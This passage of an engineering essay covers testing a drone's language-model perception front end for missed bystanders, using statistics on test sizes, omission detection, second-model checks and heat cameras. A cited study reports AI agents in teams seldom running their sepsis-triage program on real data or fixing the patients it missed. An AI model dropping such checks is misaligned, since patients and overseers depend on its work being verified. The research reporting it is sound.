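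When a person is partly hidden, the tester should measure how much of them is visible. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) does this in a simulator by producing each picture twice, once without the objects in front, which gives the exact share of the pedestrian's pixels that remain visible. The drone's tester can move a hedge across the woman in steps, instead of covering her with a grey box all at once, and note how much of her is still visible when the front end stops returning "yes".

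Both twins should include clutter, such as washing on a line, a garden statue or a heap of clothes, to test whether the front end is responding to a person or to something with a similar outline. The people should also vary, and include children, wheelchair users, people lying down and people whose skin or clothes are similar in colour to the ground behind them. Simulators tend to offer only a few standard human figures. *Fail2Drive* (2026) found that driving models relied on familiar simulator objects, such as standard cones and vehicles, instead of recognising obstacles in general. A front end adjusted in one simulator could become just as dependent on that simulator's standard figures.

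### How many scenes are enough

Suppose the front end has a miss rate m, and the tester shows it n independent scenes with someone on the lawn. The chance that it misses nobody is (1 − m)ⁿ. To support the claim that m is below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, the tester needs enough scenes that a front end with a miss rate of exactly 1 percent would get through them all without a miss no more than 5 percent of the time:

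0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That takes 299 scenes without a miss. A claim that m is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. In general, n scenes without a miss support a claim that m is below about 3/n.

Empty scenes don't count towards n, because the front end can't miss anyone in them. They measure false assertions instead.

Under the clearance rule, the error to count is `clear(S)` at an occupied spot, and the same formula applies. In the fleet's 100,000 deliveries, 1,000 spots are occupied and the core clears about 96,200 free ones. To keep the risk at a cleared spot below 1 in 10,000, the front end can wrongly clear at most about 0.96 percent of the occupied spots, and 310 scenes without an error support that limit. The limit depends on how often people are there. If 1 spot in 10 were occupied, as in a busy park, it would fall to about 0.09 percent and the test would need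 about 3,400 scenes.

A good front end can easily fail a test that allows no misses. Designers can allow a few if they use more scenes, as this table shows for a claim that the miss rate is below 1 percent:

| Misses allowed | Occupied scenes needed | Chance that a front end with a 0.5 percent miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |

The team has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for 299 scenes, gets one miss and then extends the test to 473, it gives a bad front end two chances to pass.

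An overall miss rate can hide frequent misses for one group of people. If only 15 of the 299 scenes show someone kneeling, a perfect result supports only the claim that the miss rate for kneeling people is below 18 percent, which is too high to protect the woman on the lawn. Each group needs its own 299 scenes, so five groups need 1,495. If ten groups each had a miss rate of exactly 1 percent, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would pass by luck. Using 528 scenes per group lowers that chance to 5 percent.

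### Near-copies and new versions

The formula assumes that a result in one scene gives no clue to the result in another. Suppose the 299 pictures come from 13 gardens, with 23 pictures of each. If the front end always gets either all the pictures of a garden right or all of them wrong, the test has only 13 independent trials, and a perfect result supports a miss rate below 21 percent. In general, with k pictures per garden and a correlation ρ between their results, n pictures are worth about

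n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 299 pictures are worth about 25. Cercola and colleagues had 144 scenes with obstacles but only six sites, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole sites.

Variations on one garden are therefore near-copies. They are useful for finding out what makes the front end miss people, but to estimate the miss rate, the tester should use one picture from each of many gardens, chosen to resemble the places where the drone will deliver. Running the same picture 299 times only measures how often the front end misses one particular woman in one particular garden.

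When a team switches to a new version of the language model, the count starts again at zero. The 299 results apply only to one combination of model, prompt, image size, parser and core, and changing any of these can change which people the system misses. A newer model may be better on average and still miss people whom the old one reported, so a team can't add 150 clean results from the old version to 149 from the new one. If a supplier hosts the model, the team needs a fixed version that the supplier won't replace without notice.

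The team can run the old pictures through the new version, provided nobody has used them to improve it. Otherwise the error rate can look too low, as Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) show in *Bounded Loops*. They built automatic checks on the work of AI agents, tested them with deliberately damaged work, and used the results to repair the checks. The repaired checks wrongly accepted none of 209 damaged examples, which supported an error rate of at most 1.8 percent. When the researchers damaged the work in new ways without changing the checks, the error rate was 23.3 percent. When the drone's engineers fix a miss, they should keep that picture to check that the fault doesn't return, and use unseen pictures for the next count.

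### Hazards that nobody listed

Every scene so far tests for something the tester thought of. One faulty check that Bhardwaj and colleagues found was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched only for citations to the law report series on its reference list, so an invented case in a series not on the list passed unchecked. A tester who takes scenes only from the drone's fact list makes the same mistake.

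The team can estimate how many hazards are missing by having two people list them independently. Suppose one lists 40, the other lists 30, and 24 items appear on both lists. The second person found 24 of the first person's 40 hazards, or 60 percent. If that person found 60 percent of all hazards, their 30 items suggest a total of

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about 4 are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second.

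The estimate is rough even if the lists are independent. Its standard error is about 3, so the total could well be 55. The estimate also depends on which items the team counts as the same. If the team counts "dog" and "animal" as different hazards, and splits three similar pairs, the overlap falls from 24 to 20 and the estimate rises to 60.

A more serious problem is that people with similar backgrounds think of the same hazards and overlook the same ones. Suppose there are 80 hazards, but both list-makers are drone engineers and 30 would never occur to either of them. Their lists can draw only on the other 50, so the method still gives a total of 50. The team would believe that 4 hazards were missing when the true number was 34. Similar list-makers also share more items than independent ones would, which lowers the estimate.

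The list-makers should therefore know different things. One list could come from a drone engineer and the other from a postal worker who has spent years walking into strangers' gardens. Two lists from the same language model would be a poor choice. The list-makers also shouldn't divide the work. If one covered people and the other animals, their lists would hardly overlap and the estimate would be far too high.

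Before the designers give symbols to the 22 hazards that appear on only one list, the tester can also make scenes of those hazards and count how often the front end answers the open question with `concern(S)`. This gives some idea of how the front end would handle hazards that nobody has listed, although those are probably harder to notice.

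## Catch missing facts while the agent runs

A tester who shows the front end a picture of the woman on the lawn knows what it should report. Nobody has that information during a flight, so the drone or its operators have to notice that a fact is missing without knowing which one.

False assertions are easier to notice than omissions because they give a checker something specific to check. If the front end writes `bystander(driveway)`, another program can check the driveway and find that the supposed bystander is a coat on the fence. If the front end leaves out `bystander(lawn)`, the log has no entry to check, so the program has to search the picture for anything that should have been recorded. Fixed questions limit the search to one place and one kind of thing. Even then, confirming a "no" means searching the whole lawn, while confirming a "yes" means looking at one person.

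In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how often models catch wrong and missing entries in answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers that programs use for marking. They added wrong entries to some keys and removed right entries from others. Models reviewing the keys caught the wrong entries six to seven times as often as the missing ones. After the researchers subtracted the models' false alarms about sound keys, the detection rates were 30 percent for wrong entries and 9 percent for missing ones, and the second rate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

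A reviewing step that can only delete entries makes omissions worse. A filter that removes every fact it can't confirm will remove some true `bystander` facts along with the false ones, and it can't restore any that the front end left out.

### Words that never became facts

Some omissions can be detected by finding words that the model read or wrote but didn't turn into facts. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that reports such words. It tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules, such as an airline's refund policy. Language models translate the customer's question and the chatbot's answer into logic, and a solver (a program that works out whether formulas can be true together) compares the result with the rules.

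For each statement it checks, the service returns the premises (the conditions that apply), the claims (what the chatbot concluded) and a confidence score. Two more fields, `untranslatedPremises` and `untranslatedClaims`, list parts of the original text that seemed relevant but that the models couldn't translate into logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may return VALID, because a VALID finding covers only the translated parts. The words "fake doctor's note" would probably appear in `untranslatedPremises`.

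The application has to act on that warning. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service returns findings but doesn't block anything. When text is left over, it adds a separate finding, NO_TRANSLATIONS, but the published order of severity for combining findings into one result doesn't include it. An application that reads only the combined result could get VALID and miss the warning. The finding is also ambiguous. According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding*, either the text is irrelevant or the rules have no variable for something relevant. In the garden example, the trowel would be irrelevant, while the rows of folding chairs next door would be relevant but have no variable.

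The drone can do the same with the front end's description of the picture. For each sentence, the model either writes a fact or lists the sentence as untranslated. Ordinary code should check that the model did one or the other for every sentence, because a model that omits a fact may also fail to list the sentence. If the code can't match an untranslated sentence to a list of harmless things, such as trowels, it blocks `clear(lawn)`.

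An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, first released in November 2025, report that the Amazon service is 99.4 percent sound. They ran it three times on each of 563 questions with answers, which gave 1,689 decisions. Soundness here is the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals, and there were 10 of those:

1 − 10/1,689 ≈ 99.4%

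A service that never approved anything would score 100 percent. This service approved 10 of the 558 answers it should have rejected (1.8 percent), so 5.6 percent of its 179 approvals were wrong. It approved only 169 of the 1,131 good answers (14.9 percent). An and colleagues accept this low approval rate because an answer without approval can be revised or sent to a person, much as the drone can go somewhere else when it lacks clearance.

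None of these figures covers facts missing from the input. If the description doesn't mention the woman, it contains no words about her to leave untranslated.

### Translating again and translating back

To produce the confidence score in Amazon's service, three language models translate the same text separately and the solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning. By default, all three must agree. Compared with a single translation, this reduced wrongful approvals from 27 to 10 but also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169. The check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is longer than `clear(lawn)` stays reliable even on a quiet street. A drone could run a check like this while it hovers but would need a faster one on the way down.

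The drone also needs a rule for settling disagreements between readings. A single report of `bystander` should be enough, but all the readings should agree on `clear` and `recipient`, where a false fact does the harm. A majority vote would often miss a bystander who is hard to see. If the front end reports the woman in one reading out of three on average, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one of three independent readings includes her, but only a 26 percent chance that a majority do.

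*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) makes a similar argument about security rules. A rule that a system enforces can safely be stricter than intended, but not looser. For example, one rule requires all requests to a payment service to be authenticated. A strict translation demands certificates from both sides plus a signed payment token, while a loose one accepts any valid credential. Choosing the most common translation ignores which error is dangerous, and it was unsafe in 5 of 20 cases that experts judged. Acar and Goldweber instead arrange the translations from strict to loose and ask a model, one step at a time, whether the next looser one would still guarantee what the rule requires. This was safe in all 20 cases, but they found at least 3 unsafe choices in another 152.

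The drone should compare the facts in each reading rather than the resulting landing spots. In an example from *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), reversing a "greater than" sign changes a formula's meaning but not the solver's verdict. Similarly, two readings of the garden could both lead the drone to the driveway, one because it includes the woman and the other because it includes a wire over the lawn.

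Reverse translation can start from just one reading. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had models translate 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A rule passed if a solver found the two formulas equivalent. At first 45 to 67 percent passed, depending on the model and the subject, and repairs raised this to as much as 95 percent. A separate program compared the English versions and found changes in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often in the rules that failed as in those that passed. It still found them in about 16 percent of the rules that passed. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses the same kind of round trip to detect changes of meaning in software requirements.

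A round trip can expose a missing symbol, because the two translations tended to use different substitutes when the vocabulary lacked a term that a rule needed. For example, the front end might write `obstacle(lawn)` the first time and `animal(lawn)` the second.

The round-trip check can't expose a plain omission. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that if the first translation drops a condition, the English version lacks it too, and the second translation agrees with the first. In the drone example, `candidate(lawn)` and `candidate(driveway)` become "The lawn and the driveway are possible landing spots", which becomes the same two facts. To find the omission, the checker has to compare that sentence with the source. If the source is a description that mentions the woman, the checker can test whether everything in the description follows from the sentence. The test fails because the sentence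 leaves her out. If the source is a picture, something has to look at the picture again.

### A second model

The designers might show a second model the picture and the list of facts and ask what is missing. Language models have been bad at this kind of question. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were gone. A short program can do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71 on a scale where 100 means naming every missing line and no others, and it scored only 31 on changes to software code. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code.

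Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is that a language model attends to pieces of its input, and a gap leaves nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised the scores of three models by about 42 percent on average, which supports this explanation.

Those models are old, but the weakness persisted in tests from 2026. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges did little better than chance at spotting facts deleted from medical notes, and that neither rewording the prompt nor taking a vote among eight answers made them usable. A method that helped was to have a model list the facts established in the consultation and then check each one against the note. One version flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of those without. Another flagged 36.9 percent and 6.2 percent respectively, so it still missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions.

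The drone's designers have already listed the facts to check, so the second model should answer the same fixed questions from the picture without seeing the first model's answers. Ordinary code should then compare the two sets of answers. If either model reports a person on the lawn, the core gets `bystander(lawn)`.

How much this helps depends on whether the two models miss the same people. If each misses 2 percent and their misses are independent, both miss a person in

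0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

of cases. If the second model misses half of the people whom the first misses, the figure is 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 percent, or 25 times as high. For the fleet's 1,000 occupied spots, that means 10 people instead of 0.4. Ten people among roughly 97,000 spots that both models report as empty is still a little over the designers' limit of 1 in 10,000.

Different models are likely to miss some of the same facts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong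 answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent.

The drone's designers can't work out from these percentages how many misses two models share. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong models always agree. The team has to use scenes from its own tests to count how often the second model misses a person whom the first has missed. To show that the joint miss rate is as low as 0.04 percent, it would need about 7,500 scenes with a person in them and no joint miss, so few teams will be able to claim that their models fail independently.

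On 98.4 percent of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. That doesn't help someone answering a legal question, who can't tell which model is right, but it helps the drone somewhat, because the drone turns away if any model reports a person. Using more models this way also produces more false reports. If 15 models each independently report a bystander at 2 percent of the empty spots, the drone will turn away from 26 percent of those spots.

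A second model can also make the first less careful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but it couldn't do both. Either a single agent did the work or a manager divided it among eight others. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only 1 and 5 points with two less capable models.

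Agents in teams less often ran the finished program on real data, discovered that it missed patients, or tried to fix the problem after discovering it. Those three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller (3 to 17 points) and the same explanation fit less well.

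Those agents divided a job between them, whereas the drone's two models would each do the whole job, so the effect may be weaker. Still, the designers shouldn't tell either model that another will check its answers. They should also have one piece of code decide on clearance, and it should require a full set of answers from both models.

### A sensor that bypasses the language model

A heat camera can detect the woman without any model describing her. Ordinary code looks for a warm patch of roughly the right size and writes `warm(lawn)`, and the core withholds clearance until something explains the patch. The code doesn't have to distinguish a person from a dog or a barbecue.

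Such a sensor can be much less accurate than a second language model and still prevent more landings on people, because what counts is how often it misses the people whom the front end has already missed. In this comparison, the front end misses 20 of 1,000 people:

| Second check | Share of all people it misses | Share it misses of the 20 | People both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model with independent misses | 2% | 2% | 0.4 |
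| Another model with shared misses | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| Heat camera with independent misses | 20% | 20% | 4 |

With the heat camera, the risk at a spot that looks empty falls to about 1 in 24,000, well within the designers' limit. But the heat camera's misses are never completely independent of the ordinary camera's. A hedge can hide the woman from both, and on a hot afternoon the lawn may be as warm as she is. A small model that detects people in the ordinary camera's picture would bypass the language model, but it could still miss her because of glare or because the software shrank her to six grey pixels.

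Disagreements between the sensor and the front end also provide an estimate of the miss rate, which the operating logs lack. Suppose the heat camera detects 800 of the 1,000 people and the front end reports nobody in 16 of those cases, which suggests a miss rate of 16/800, or 2 percent. To find omissions, reviewers need to check only the pictures in which the heat camera found a warm patch and the front end found no one, instead of about 4,850 random pictures for each omission. If the two tend to miss the same people, the estimate will be too low.

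### Counting how often the rule applies

The core can record every time it uses the plan that removes an occupied spot. Suppose people are present at 1 percent of landing spots. If the front end reports them all, the chance that 1,000 deliveries pass without a single use of the rule is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

A count of zero after 1,000 deliveries therefore almost certainly means something has broken. An update may have renamed `bystander` to `person`, or the parser may be rejecting every line that contains it. The check takes almost no effort and doesn't require knowing who was on any particular lawn. It works best with a separate count for each rule and each software version, so that you can trace a sudden drop to the change that caused it.

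Counting how often the rule is applied can't detect a 2 percent miss rate in practice. With that miss rate, the rule is applied to people at 0.98 percent of spots instead of 1 percent, so the expected count in 100,000 deliveries falls from 1,000 to 980. Chance alone commonly moves the count by about 30. The expected shortfall would reach twice the normal variation only after roughly a million deliveries, and by then the front end would have missed 200 people. The operators would also have to know the true share of occupied spots very precisely, although it changes with the weather and the school holidays. False reports make the count even less reliable, because coats and statues also trigger the rule. In the fleet, false reports account for 1,980 of the rule's 2,960 uses.

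Larger failures are visible in the count. If the front end started to miss half of all people, the count over 10,000 deliveries would fall from about 296 to 248, a drop of nearly three times the normal variation.

For rare facts, even a count of zero is weak evidence of a fault. If a child collects the drugs in 1 delivery in 10,000, a fleet could easily go 10,000 deliveries without using the rule about children. The operators can instead put a stored picture of a child through the front end before each flight and confirm that `child` reaches the core. This test will catch a broken parser, but an easy picture won't reveal subtle misses.

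### When the drone finds a gap

A missing answer, a leftover sentence, a disagreement between two readings and an unexplained warm patch all mean that the drone doesn't know enough to land. The core can record the spot as unknown, but it still has to do something next. AWS advises applications in a similar position to revise the answer, ask the user, or give the answer with a caveat, but the last option isn't available to a drone deciding whether to land.

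Looking again is usually the fastest response, but it doesn't work when the front end has no symbol for what it detects. An and colleagues had a model revise rejected answers for up to five rounds. Of the answers that lacked a condition, 69 percent were eventually approved, compared with 40 percent of those with untranslated text and 25 percent of those that the three models had translated differently. Changing the rules' vocabulary often worked better for the last two groups. The drone can't change that vocabulary in the air, so one more look is enough before it tries something else.

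The drone can also ask the model a narrower question, such as what the blue patch behind the roses is, which takes a second or two. Messaging the customer to ask whether the lawn is empty takes longer, and the customer may not reply if she is the woman kneeling on it with her gloves on. The drone must not treat silence as a yes. Even a yes goes out of date as quickly as any other clearance, so the drone must still look again on the way down.

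Holding gives the other responses time to work, but the battery limits how long the drone can hold. If it has 12 minutes of flight left, needs 7 to get home and must keep 2 in reserve, it has 3 minutes in total to look, ask and wait. It should hover to one side of the lawn, because if it fails while waiting it will come down on whatever is below.

The last option is to hand the decision to a human operator, who may recognise a memorial service at a glance. The operator should see the picture and the reason for the doubt before seeing the model's answers, which may include a false denial. But operators are likely to be busiest when the drones need them most. If fog stops five drones at once and each decision takes a minute, one operator can decide for three of them before the other two have to leave.

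When the 3 minutes run out, the drone abandons the spot and flies home. In an emergency landing it can't wait for an operator or a customer, and perhaps not even for the language model. A heat camera produces several pictures a second, so a check with it may be the only one the drone can still make.
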